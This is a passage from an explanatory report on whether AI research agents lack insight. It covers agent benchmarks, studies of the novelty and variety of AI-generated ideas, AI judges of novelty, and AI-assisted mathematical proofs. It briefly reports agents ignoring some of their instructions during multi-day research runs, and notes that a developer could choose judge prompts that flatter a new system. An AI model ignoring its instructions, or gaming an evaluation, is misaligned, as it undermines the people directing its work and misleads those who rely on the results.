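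| Experiments too limited to support the claims | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex was the most honest agent, but it often avoided error by attempting little, and many of its papers were described as pilot studies. Rerunning its machine learning projects on faster chips did not raise its scores, so hardware was probably not the main constraint. The study provides less evidence about ideas, because the human inspectors considered novelty too subjective to judge. The AI reviews did cover novelty, and they gave every agent its lowest marks for experimental rigor.

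FrontierML, from the company Synthetic Sciences, gives agents up to 12 hours and high-end chips for each of 25 machine learning challenges. The agents have to devise their own experiments and measures of success, whereas most scored tasks provide both. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November that all five models in the first test fell below the target.

Agents may also learn little from repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI found little evidence that they improved. Kirgis and colleagues add that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not get better over 30 attempts, even though they could write notes on what they had learned. Playing a board game isn't research, but researchers also need to learn from failed experiments.

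### Results on newer models

Most of these tests used models that are no longer the best available. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their shadow evaluations with newer models and more papers. For now, the most informative results come from a scored test that separates choosing experiments from programming them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models direct research on eight unpublished tasks, such as selecting training data. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate agent wrote all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. If that attempt took 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model took 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

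Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert. Choosing experiments well is part of research taste, so this is evidence that taste is within reach of current systems.

But the tasks still had a clear score. In a variation on four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to build their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores.

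The study also looked for new ideas. A language model sorted 540 of the models' submissions into four groups: tuned versions of known methods, combinations of known parts, methods with a modified part, and methods with a newly invented part. None of these submissions had an invented part, and neither did any from the human experts. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned versions, 72% were combinations and 8% had a modified part. Yang and colleagues had no such human comparison when they measured how far agents' designs were from existing ones. The comparison suggests that skilled people also rely on known ideas when they have 40 hours of chip time and a score to raise. A test of this kind therefore can't show whether models could invent something if a problem required it.

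Newer models are still worse than experts at checking whether an improvement is real. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. But newer models do make better use of their time than older ones. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

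Choosing a question may be harder for AI models than choosing an experiment. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (November 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The subject was political economy, so the result may not apply to AI research, where models' training data includes a great deal about which questions turned out to matter.

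Epoch AI has also tested models on its employees' work, which includes planning research projects as well as unrelated tasks such as graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about 65% of the requirements on average. A November follow-up, summarized in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

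### Sorting the failures

An agent can fail at research because it has no good ideas, picks the wrong idea, tests an idea badly, or responds badly when an idea doesn't work. The evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others.

| Failure | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or a complication |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ideas | Neither model in InnovationEval found a method close to SDPO | The agents' first hypotheses in the shadow evaluations resembled the experts' |
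| Poor choice among ideas | The persona agent ignored two of its three planned methods | Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts when it had a score |
| Poor testing | About half of the ResearchArena papers had experiments that were too limited | Rates varied widely between agents, from 26% to 82% |
| Poor persistence or backtracking | Neither shadow-evaluation agent started over; models did not improve at a board game | Newer models keep improving for longer on scored tasks |

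Poor testing has the broadest support, because it appears in almost every study and in models from several companies. It also helps explain why agents seem to give up both too early and too late. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO, which works, after a few bad results, while the agents in the shadow evaluations spent days polishing papers that their own reviewers kept rejecting. Both misjudged the evidence: Fable 5.1 treated a small failed experiment as decisive, and the other agents took repeated rejections to mean that their papers needed better wording.

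### Which failures "lack of insight" describes

Poor testing is not a lack of insight in any of the three senses. A researcher who draws a conclusion from one small dataset needs more data or better statistics. Poor testing may also be easier to fix, because a project leader can require repeated runs and larger samples. But the agents in the shadow evaluations ignored some of their instructions as the days went by, so a written rule might not be enough.

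Choosing poorly is a failure of research taste. People sometimes describe good taste as insight, but good taste doesn't require restructuring or a new idea. The persona agent already had two more methods on its list and only needed to try them.

The objection predicts that AI agents will fail because they lack ideas. InnovationEval provides the most direct evidence of this, but the evidence comes from two models and one method, and execution problems explain some unknown part of the shortfall.

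Poor backtracking is harder to classify. Returning to an untried method takes no insight, but the alarm agent had reached an impasse after rejecting everything on its list. It needed either to test its old ideas properly or to see the problem in a new way, which would be restructuring. Kirgis and colleagues describe this failure as a lack of creative problem solving, though some of them preferred to call it a failure of reasoning. The candidate explanations included functional fixedness, as in the puzzle with the candle and the box of tacks.

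The agents' hypotheses resembled the experts' early approaches, which were not necessarily the ones that worked. The experts may have succeeded because they tested similar ideas more carefully, or because their early failures led them to a better idea. Only the first explanation would rule out a lack of insight in the agents. Weak testing makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, because an agent that doesn't test its first ideas properly can't find out whether it needs another.

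An experiment could test whether agents lack the right ideas or fail to make good use of the ideas they have. Researchers who don't know the answer would test the agents' early hypotheses with the same budget, and agents would test the experts' final idea. If the researchers succeeded, the main problem would be what the agents did with their ideas. If the researchers failed but the agents succeeded, the agents would have been missing the idea itself. Epoch AI has tried giving agents the experts' idea for a single method, and its agents still fell short.

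## How AI-generated research ideas are rated

When an agent carries out a whole project, weak testing can hide a good idea. Other studies avoid this problem by judging written ideas without testing them. Critics claim that AI ideas aren't new, that they are too alike, and that AI can't tell which of them are good. Only the first claim describes the lack of new ideas that the objection depends on. A system with many new ideas but poor judgment would mainly waste computing power testing the bad ones.

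### Whether the ideas are new

In an early comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 researchers write ideas on seven topics about language models. Another 79 researchers rated these ideas and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The AI ideas scored higher for novelty, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers rated the resulting papers, the AI ideas had lost their lead, because their scores had fallen further than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality.

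A proposal's rating therefore partly reflects how promising it sounds. It makes sense that effectiveness ratings would fall once someone ran the experiments. The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because running an experiment can't change what other people have already published. Perhaps reviewers recognized some ideas as familiar methods once they could see exactly what the ideas involved.

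*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used stronger human ideas. They came from some of the highest-rated papers at ICLR, a leading AI conference, and the papers' reviewers had agreed that they were original. The AI ideas came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more than a year old and had been given only the name of a research area. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas without knowing their source, found the human idea more novel in every pair, and judged none of the AI ideas novel. The result shows that a quick suggestion from an older model falls short of a field's best work, but it is weak evidence of what a current agent could propose after reading the literature.

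How a system searches for ideas also affects how they are rated. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several systems and found that those built to run whole projects proposed the most feasible ideas. One of these, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also proposed the least original ideas. A system that has to implement its own ideas may benefit from choosing safe ones, so its proposals could be less original than the model is capable of. More computing power can also improve ratings. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compare AI ideas head to head, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked higher when an agent framework had it repeatedly criticize and revise its ideas, which took seven times as much text.

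In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) asked more than 100 research group leaders to rate over 4,400 AI-generated ideas personalized for them. The leaders found about a quarter of the ideas interesting. This fraction is hard to interpret without knowing how many of a colleague's suggestions they would have found interesting.

The first claim is best supported when it is limited to choosing research questions. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems sets of five related papers and asked for new ideas. A language model then compared each idea with its starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a new research question, while 90.4% proposed a new method. "New" here means only that the five starting papers lacked it. The result fits Hall and Myers's finding that models design studies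 better than they choose questions. It would help to know how often human researchers pose a new question after reading the same five papers.

### A survey of 6,749 scientists

A much larger survey, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but not AI. It started from 121,640 recent preprints. A language model separately extracted each preprint's hypotheses and the puzzle that had prompted them. Twenty-six models then received the puzzle and its background, but not the hypotheses, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the preprint contained.

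Bao and colleagues sent each paper's authors five AI-generated hypotheses about the puzzle their paper addressed. The authors rated how novel and feasible each hypothesis was, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they were to pursue it. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field and lowest in social science.

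These raters knew the problems unusually well, but they also knew the hypotheses came from AI. They did not rate human hypotheses in the same way, so the survey can't show whether AI ideas are better or worse than human ones.

The clearest difference was in null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, such as that a drug does not lower blood pressure. People rarely proposed these, but every model proposed them far less often, including a system that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this habit from the published literature, because scientists seldom publish null results or failed experiments. They acknowledge that the comparison has a weakness, since the human researchers may have had preliminary results that led them to expect no effect, and the models did not.

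In AI research, a comparable idea would be that a component everyone uses is unnecessary. The designers of the transformer, for example, proposed that reading a text in order was unnecessary. If models rarely suggest that something doesn't matter, they might miss such simplifications. A developer could partly compensate by having agents remove each component in turn, since that requires no insight into which one is unnecessary.

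The best single predictor of a scientist's willingness to pursue an AI hypothesis was its similarity to their own. Scientists also gave far more weight to a hypothesis's probability than to its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, even after accounting for their ratings. These preferences make it harder to test the objection with expert ratings. An idea that changes how researchers conceive of a problem would look unfamiliar and improbable at first, so these raters would tend to pass over the kind of idea that the objection says AI lacks.

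It is uncertain how far the results apply to AI research. Bao and colleagues left out the preprint server that AI researchers mainly use, partly because 73% of its papers don't test hypotheses in the traditional way. Machine learning researchers more often build a method and see whether it works.

### Whether the ideas are too alike

A thousand versions of the same idea are worth little more than one, even if the idea is new. Bao and colleagues measured how similar hypotheses were using embeddings, which are lists of numbers assigned so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Models without extended reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models proposed a wider range, statistically indistinguishable from that of the human authors.

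Tang and Yang reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 219,655 AI ideas in 155 research areas. They used five language models, each in five setups that ranged from a single prompt to teams of agents that rank one another's hypotheses. Their main measure was breadth:

breadth = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of ideas in an area

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a breadth of 0 would mean all the ideas were the same. Tang and Yang also measured how far each idea was from the average of its five starting papers, and compared this distance with that of later human-written papers that cited at least one of the five.

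| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's most common keywords in the next year | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The gap in breadth is consistent but small, at 7.5%. The human papers came from many research groups with different equipment, funding and interests, while each set of AI ideas came from a few models following similar instructions. A fairer comparison might give the models different backgrounds and goals. The gap in distance is larger, but a later paper can cite an earlier one for a minor reason, such as borrowing its data, and then study something else. The citation scores are the weakest evidence. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang used the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. This method predicted the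 citations of actual papers poorly (a correlation of 0.155).

Four of the five models were small open models. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, at 0.518, though its ideas matched human papers on the citation score. This may be compatible with the survey's result for reasoning models, since several models could give varied answers to one puzzle while a single model repeats the same themes across a research area. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* also found that stronger models produced better individual ideas but added less and less variety.

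Neither study shows that variety improves research. A team at Meta tested this directly. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, looked at the first few plans agents made in machine learning competitions and recorded which type of model each plan would train. They then calculated the entropy of these choices:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

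Here pᵢ is the share of plans that use type i. An agent that always chose the same type would score 0, and one that chose each of four types equally often would score 2. This measure compares an agent's plans only with each other, whereas Yang and colleagues compared agents' finished designs with human ones.

Across 11,000 attempts, agents with more varied plans won more medals (a correlation of 0.57). But the agents fell into two clusters, one with stronger language models and one with weaker ones, so general ability could explain much of the correlation. The researchers therefore ran an experiment on 22 tasks, telling some agents to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% in one agent framework and from 47.0% to 38.6% in another.

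About half of this drop came from two tasks that involved converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with less varied plans kept trying to use the same language model, couldn't get it working, and ran out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with it too, but they had alternatives. Variety therefore helped partly by making programming failures less damaging, a benefit that should shrink as agents become better programmers. It is still uncertain whether variety also helps agents find better ideas.

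The study also suggests that sameness depends partly on setup. OpenAI's o3 chose one of two model types in 70% of its plans with one framework, while its two most common types made up only 39% with another. Anthropic's agents likewise explored more widely when each started from a different direction. The second claim is therefore well supported as a description of how many systems behave by default, but not as a fixed limit on what they can do.

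### Why novelty is hard to grade

Researchers have no standard measure of novelty. Demes (2026), in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, points out that expert review is slow and subjective, and that citations reflect how much a paper was used more than how new it was. Automatic measures, such as the distance between an idea's embedding and that of its background, take little effort to compute, but Bao and colleagues tested seven and found that they agreed only weakly with the scientists' own ratings.

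Many developers of idea-generating systems therefore ask a language model to judge novelty, to filter the ideas and to report how good they are. Sternlicht and colleagues tested how reliable this is. They searched ICLR reviews for comments on originality and kept highly rated papers that reviewers agreed were original and poorly rated papers that reviewers agreed were not. They also assumed that simple AI ideas were less novel than the original papers, and the professor made 30 comparisons to check this assumption. Six models then judged ideas singly or in pairs.

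Small changes in wording often changed GPT-5.4's verdicts. When told that reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel, it usually chose the human idea over the AI one. When the researchers asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers, it changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 points. This inconsistency is a problem whichever ideas were more novel, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. It persisted when the researchers rewrote all the ideas in the same format, so differences in writing style don't explain it.

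Giving the judges related papers helped little. In one case, a judge had correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel. After being given papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. The same reasoning would count against the transformer, whose main ingredients had also been published before. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web search, scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much.

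AI judges could accidentally make one system look more inventive than another. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, rewording the judges' prompt changed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. A developer who tried several prompts could easily find one that favored a new system.

AI judges have other biases. The judges that Bao and colleagues tested rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own and rarely gave very high or very low scores. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same preference for middling scores in six models that judged 1,381 ideas written by experts. Judges may also respond to claims of originality. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined 99,245 journal articles and found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts with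 phrases claiming novelty. They caution that some of those articles may really have been more novel.

### Whether AI can tell which ideas are good

A new idea isn't always worth pursuing. According to the blog post *The Novelty Problem*, the AI judge in the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto agreed with human reviewers only slightly more often than chance. When one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand, the average overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34, so the model had produced better ideas than the ones it selected.

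The TastyBench benchmark tested whether models could predict which research would matter. Its developers collected papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and ranked 38 of them by how quickly they gained citations over the next 15 months. Models received a summary of each paper's method without its results, and chose the more promising of two papers at a time. The developers combined these choices into a ranking and compared it with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking poorly, even when the prompt asked specifically about citations, and longer summaries didn't help much.

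This is weak evidence of poor taste. Citations also depend on who wrote a paper, how well they publicized it and whether they released usable code, and a summary of the method includes none of this. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the models only had to rank successful papers, not tell them apart from failures. No human experts attempted the task, and they might have done no better. The developers concluded only that the models did not have superhuman taste. All three models are also now old.

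For Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score AI-written proposals for AI safety research and discuss their disagreements. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which these researchers' preferences were fairly clear. Baig et al. estimate that another researcher would pick the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing because there are so few pairs.

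*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. However, the test scores proposals on their resemblance to human research, so a good idea that nobody else had would score low.

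The most favorable result comes from *InsightPro* (2026), in which three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 AI ideas on six qualities, including novelty and importance. The model's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, while the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. Soundness was the only quality on which the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed among themselves. The sample is small, and the Ai2 study is a reason to check whether the agreement holds across several differently worded prompts. But the result suggests that the newest models may judge ideas about as well as a typical expert.

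Training can also improve judgment. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on their scientists' ratings, then tested it on new pairs of hypotheses. In biology, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time. An AI judge without this training, tested on all the fields together, agreed with the scientists 43% of the time, worse than guessing. Some of what people call research taste can therefore be learned from examples, although such a model would also learn the experts' current prejudices.

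The third claim was well supported for models released up to early 2026, but it is now in doubt. Almost all of these tests measure agreement with experts, who often disagree with each other and whose ratings of AI ideas changed after researchers carried out the ideas. In a better test, models and experts would rank the same proposals, and researchers would then carry out all of them, including those everyone disliked. This would measure the hit rate, the share of chosen ideas that work. Such a test would be expensive in most fields, but where testing ideas costs little, a system can try them instead of judging them in advance.

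## What AI proofs in mathematics show

In mathematics, ideas are easy to test because a computer can check any proof written in a suitable language, the best known of which is Lean. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems that nobody had solved before, so the systems can't have copied complete solutions from their training data. These results are the strongest evidence against the objection's third premise, that current systems lack the process behind new ideas or any equivalent.

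| Result | Who posed the problem | Who supplied the approach | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | Levent Alpöge at first, then Claude | Lean and several independent proof checkers |
| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | Computer scientists, decades ago | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | The three human authors |
| Faster Fourier transforms | Computer scientists, decades ago | OpenAI's AI | Lean, for the final result |
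| Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions | The Clay Mathematics Institute, in 2000 | OpenAI's AI, using earlier human work | A computer and five outside experts |

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers (numbers with a real part and an imaginary part). It states that every input where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from a well-understood set. These zeros determine how much the number of primes below a given number differs from its expected value.

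On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques from a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

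He singled out one of Claude's suggestions. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof of it uses multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 1, which can be found by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the original hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, each playing the same role as increasing the multiplicity by one. For numbers up to a million, the chain would have about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this step alone to astonish other mathematicians.

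According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the lifts help with the hardest of three steps. The proof works with sums such as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, and Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. The last two terms subtract the sum's expected value, so G(y) measures how irregular the primes are.

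The first step shows that a combination of such sums stays below roughly √y throughout certain ranges, which can start as far along the number line as one likes. The second shows that a zero with a real part greater than ½ would contradict this bound. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so ruling out zeros to the right also rules out zeros to the left.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

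### What is new in the proof

People had named this problem in advance as a test of original thinking. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. As late as October, Tao thought an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, argues in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that because people had chosen this problem most often as a test, it is harder to argue that it just happened to be easy for AI, as a skeptic could suspect of the famous problems AI had solved earlier.

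It is still uncertain whether the proof meets Tao's standard. The neuroscientist Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. He used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs, three of them by humans, into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29%). This is only weak evidence of a new connection, because the sorting relied mainly on the names of files and results, and a link between two fields may be routine.

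Mathematicians can't yet explain the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument, written with three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in more familiar terms, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

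Some of the difficulty came from how Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. People can also learn from AI proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker result, and it quotes a mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

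In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people insight and understanding, and they think the AI proofs have failed to do this. This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians want to gain from reading a proof, but it doesn't count against the system's ability to produce ideas. In AI research, a training method that works is useful even if nobody knows why it works.

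### How much Alpöge contributed

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided it extensively over several months. The argument has some merit, because it was Alpöge who noticed that a toy problem had a counterpart in the full one, which is a good candidate for restructuring. An earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August, also suggests that his guidance mattered. When someone asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, Claude didn't resolve it but found a different new result, which Alpöge and another mathematician then examined.

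However, both the guidance and the available techniques had changed by November. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a related technique called the Stepanov determinant, and ends on November 16. Nobody has tested whether Claude could have gone from that technique to the proof without him.

Alpöge's account meets the checks for reliability better than most discovery stories do. He published it, with dates, four days after finishing. He works for the company that makes Claude, which gives him a reason to praise it, but he also has a reason to claim credit for himself. Instead, he admitted he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages, so it would be hard to attribute those stages to his guidance.

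### Spanning trees and Fourier transforms

Human guidance contributed less to the next result. Suppose an engineer has a list of possible cables between towns, each with a price, and wants the cheapest set that connects every town. This set is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists wanted a method that always finds it in linear time, meaning that doubling the list's length only about doubles the work. They already had one that relied on random choices, but for decades nobody found one that worked without them.

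Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on November 23, in a paper that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. This is strong testimony, because researchers usually have reason to claim a paper's main ideas as their own. Aaronson says such use of AI has become standard.

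A defender of the objection could reply that a spanning-tree algorithm is a smaller achievement than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be. But the defender would then be dismissing each result for a different reason, one because a human guided the work and the other because the problem was less profound.

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The standard method needs about n log n steps for n measurements. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson discusses algorithms that OpenAI released on October 6, which its AI had generated. They compute the Fourier transform, and multiply large integers, in very slightly fewer steps than that. On November 24, OpenAI proved that in the standard theoretical model the best possible number for the Fourier transform is about

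n × √(log n)

With a million measurements and base-2 logarithms, n log n is about 20 million and the new figure is about 4.5 million. Both leave out constant factors, which could cancel the saving in practice.

Experts had widely believed that no multiplication algorithm could improve on n log n. A system that only repeated the views in its training data would have repeated this one, so the result is good evidence of a new idea. Like the transformer, it required doubting an assumption that most of the field shared.

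### Why the origin of an idea is hard to establish

On October 26, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

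The complaint affects how much of the proof counts as the AI's idea, not whether the proof is correct. An idea can come from a model's training data, from something a person typed, or from the model's own search, and the finished proof may look the same in each case. Lean makes the source harder to identify because it checks only whether each step follows logically.

OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, led to a similar dispute. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may be hard to tell where even their own ideas came from.

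Dated records of everything people and models wrote would settle some of these questions. Without them, it makes sense to assume that published accounts overstate how much the AI systems did alone. But the systems still contributed something. If earlier human work had been enough, experts who knew it well could have finished the proofs, and for years they had not.

### New ideas without a known process

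These results show that AI systems can produce new ideas, including some that experts had failed to find for decades, but not that they produce ideas as people do. Zador compares the search for the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining far more moves than a person could. A proof is a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and a model trained on every field can search more widely than any mathematician.

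The comparison may exaggerate the role of brute force. Even a very fast computer could not try every argument of this length, so Claude must have had some way of choosing promising steps. Herbert Simon would have called this recognition. Claude may instead have suddenly changed how it represented the problem, and a finished proof doesn't show which happened.

According to the third premise, AI has neither the human process nor any equivalent of it. The claim that it has no equivalent is no longer plausible for well-posed mathematical questions. A defender can still claim that AI lacks the human process itself, but that alone is no reason to expect automation to take longer.

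### Whether the ability carries over to AI research

Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. Williams is less certain, because the intelligence behind the proof might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. However, he notes that improving AI models seems to involve similar mathematics.

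Mathematics and AI research differ mainly in their feedback. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes. Running the checker again would give the same verdict. A training experiment may take days on expensive chips, and its result is noisy.

Certainty matters more as an argument gets longer. According to Rubinstein, the final theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, which are separate definitions and results. Suppose each had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all of them were right would be

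(1 − 0.000001)^1,484,729 ≈ 0.23

Such a proof would probably contain an error. Lean avoids this by rejecting any step that doesn't follow, so an AI can safely build on everything it has proved. AI researchers have no equivalent, and one mistaken conclusion can misdirect all the work that follows. The agents in the shadow evaluations, for example, rejected promising hypotheses after weak tests and never returned to them.

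Questions in AI research can also be less precisely defined than those in mathematics. Mathlib contained a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge began, but a goal such as making a model more honest has no agreed statement, and researchers may discover halfway through that they were measuring the wrong thing. In July, Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding ultimately means knowing what to ask. The AI proofs provide little evidence about whether AI has this ability, because people had posed the problems. Claude's unplanned result in August is a partial exception, because Claude recognized that it had found something worth writing up.

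On the other hand, much of AI research has a measurable target, as the work on Muon and Chinchilla did. Some tasks are even closer to mathematics. If an AI rewrites a program to run the same calculation faster, a computer can check the answers and time the new program within minutes. Researchers can also reduce noise by paying for more runs, so part of the difference between AI research and mathematics is cost.

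This reply is weaker for ideas that show their value only in very large models, where each test is expensive, and it doesn't help with choosing the target. There is also some direct evidence that mathematical ability doesn't carry over automatically to AI research. Fortune reported in July that Alpöge and Fable 5 had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Yet Fable 5 produced no improvement in InnovationEval, where it had a measurable target but needed expensive, noisy experiments.

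The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Fable 5 had an expert mathematician's guidance on the conjecture but no guidance in InnovationEval, where Anthropic's limits on its AI research abilities may also have held it back. A better test would give the same model, without human guidance, a set of unsolved mathematical problems and a set of unseen training methods to match. It could also add noise to the mathematical feedback by having the checker sometimes give the wrong verdict. If the model's results in mathematics then fell to the level of its results in AI research, the quality of the feedback would explain the gap better than a lack of ideas.

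## What forecasts assume about insight

Forecasters have to turn this mixed evidence into dates, and many also draw on what AI companies report about their own research. The dates differ partly because forecasters make different assumptions, rarely stated outright, about whether AI research needs insight and whether anything can replace it.

### Company reports of AI doing AI research

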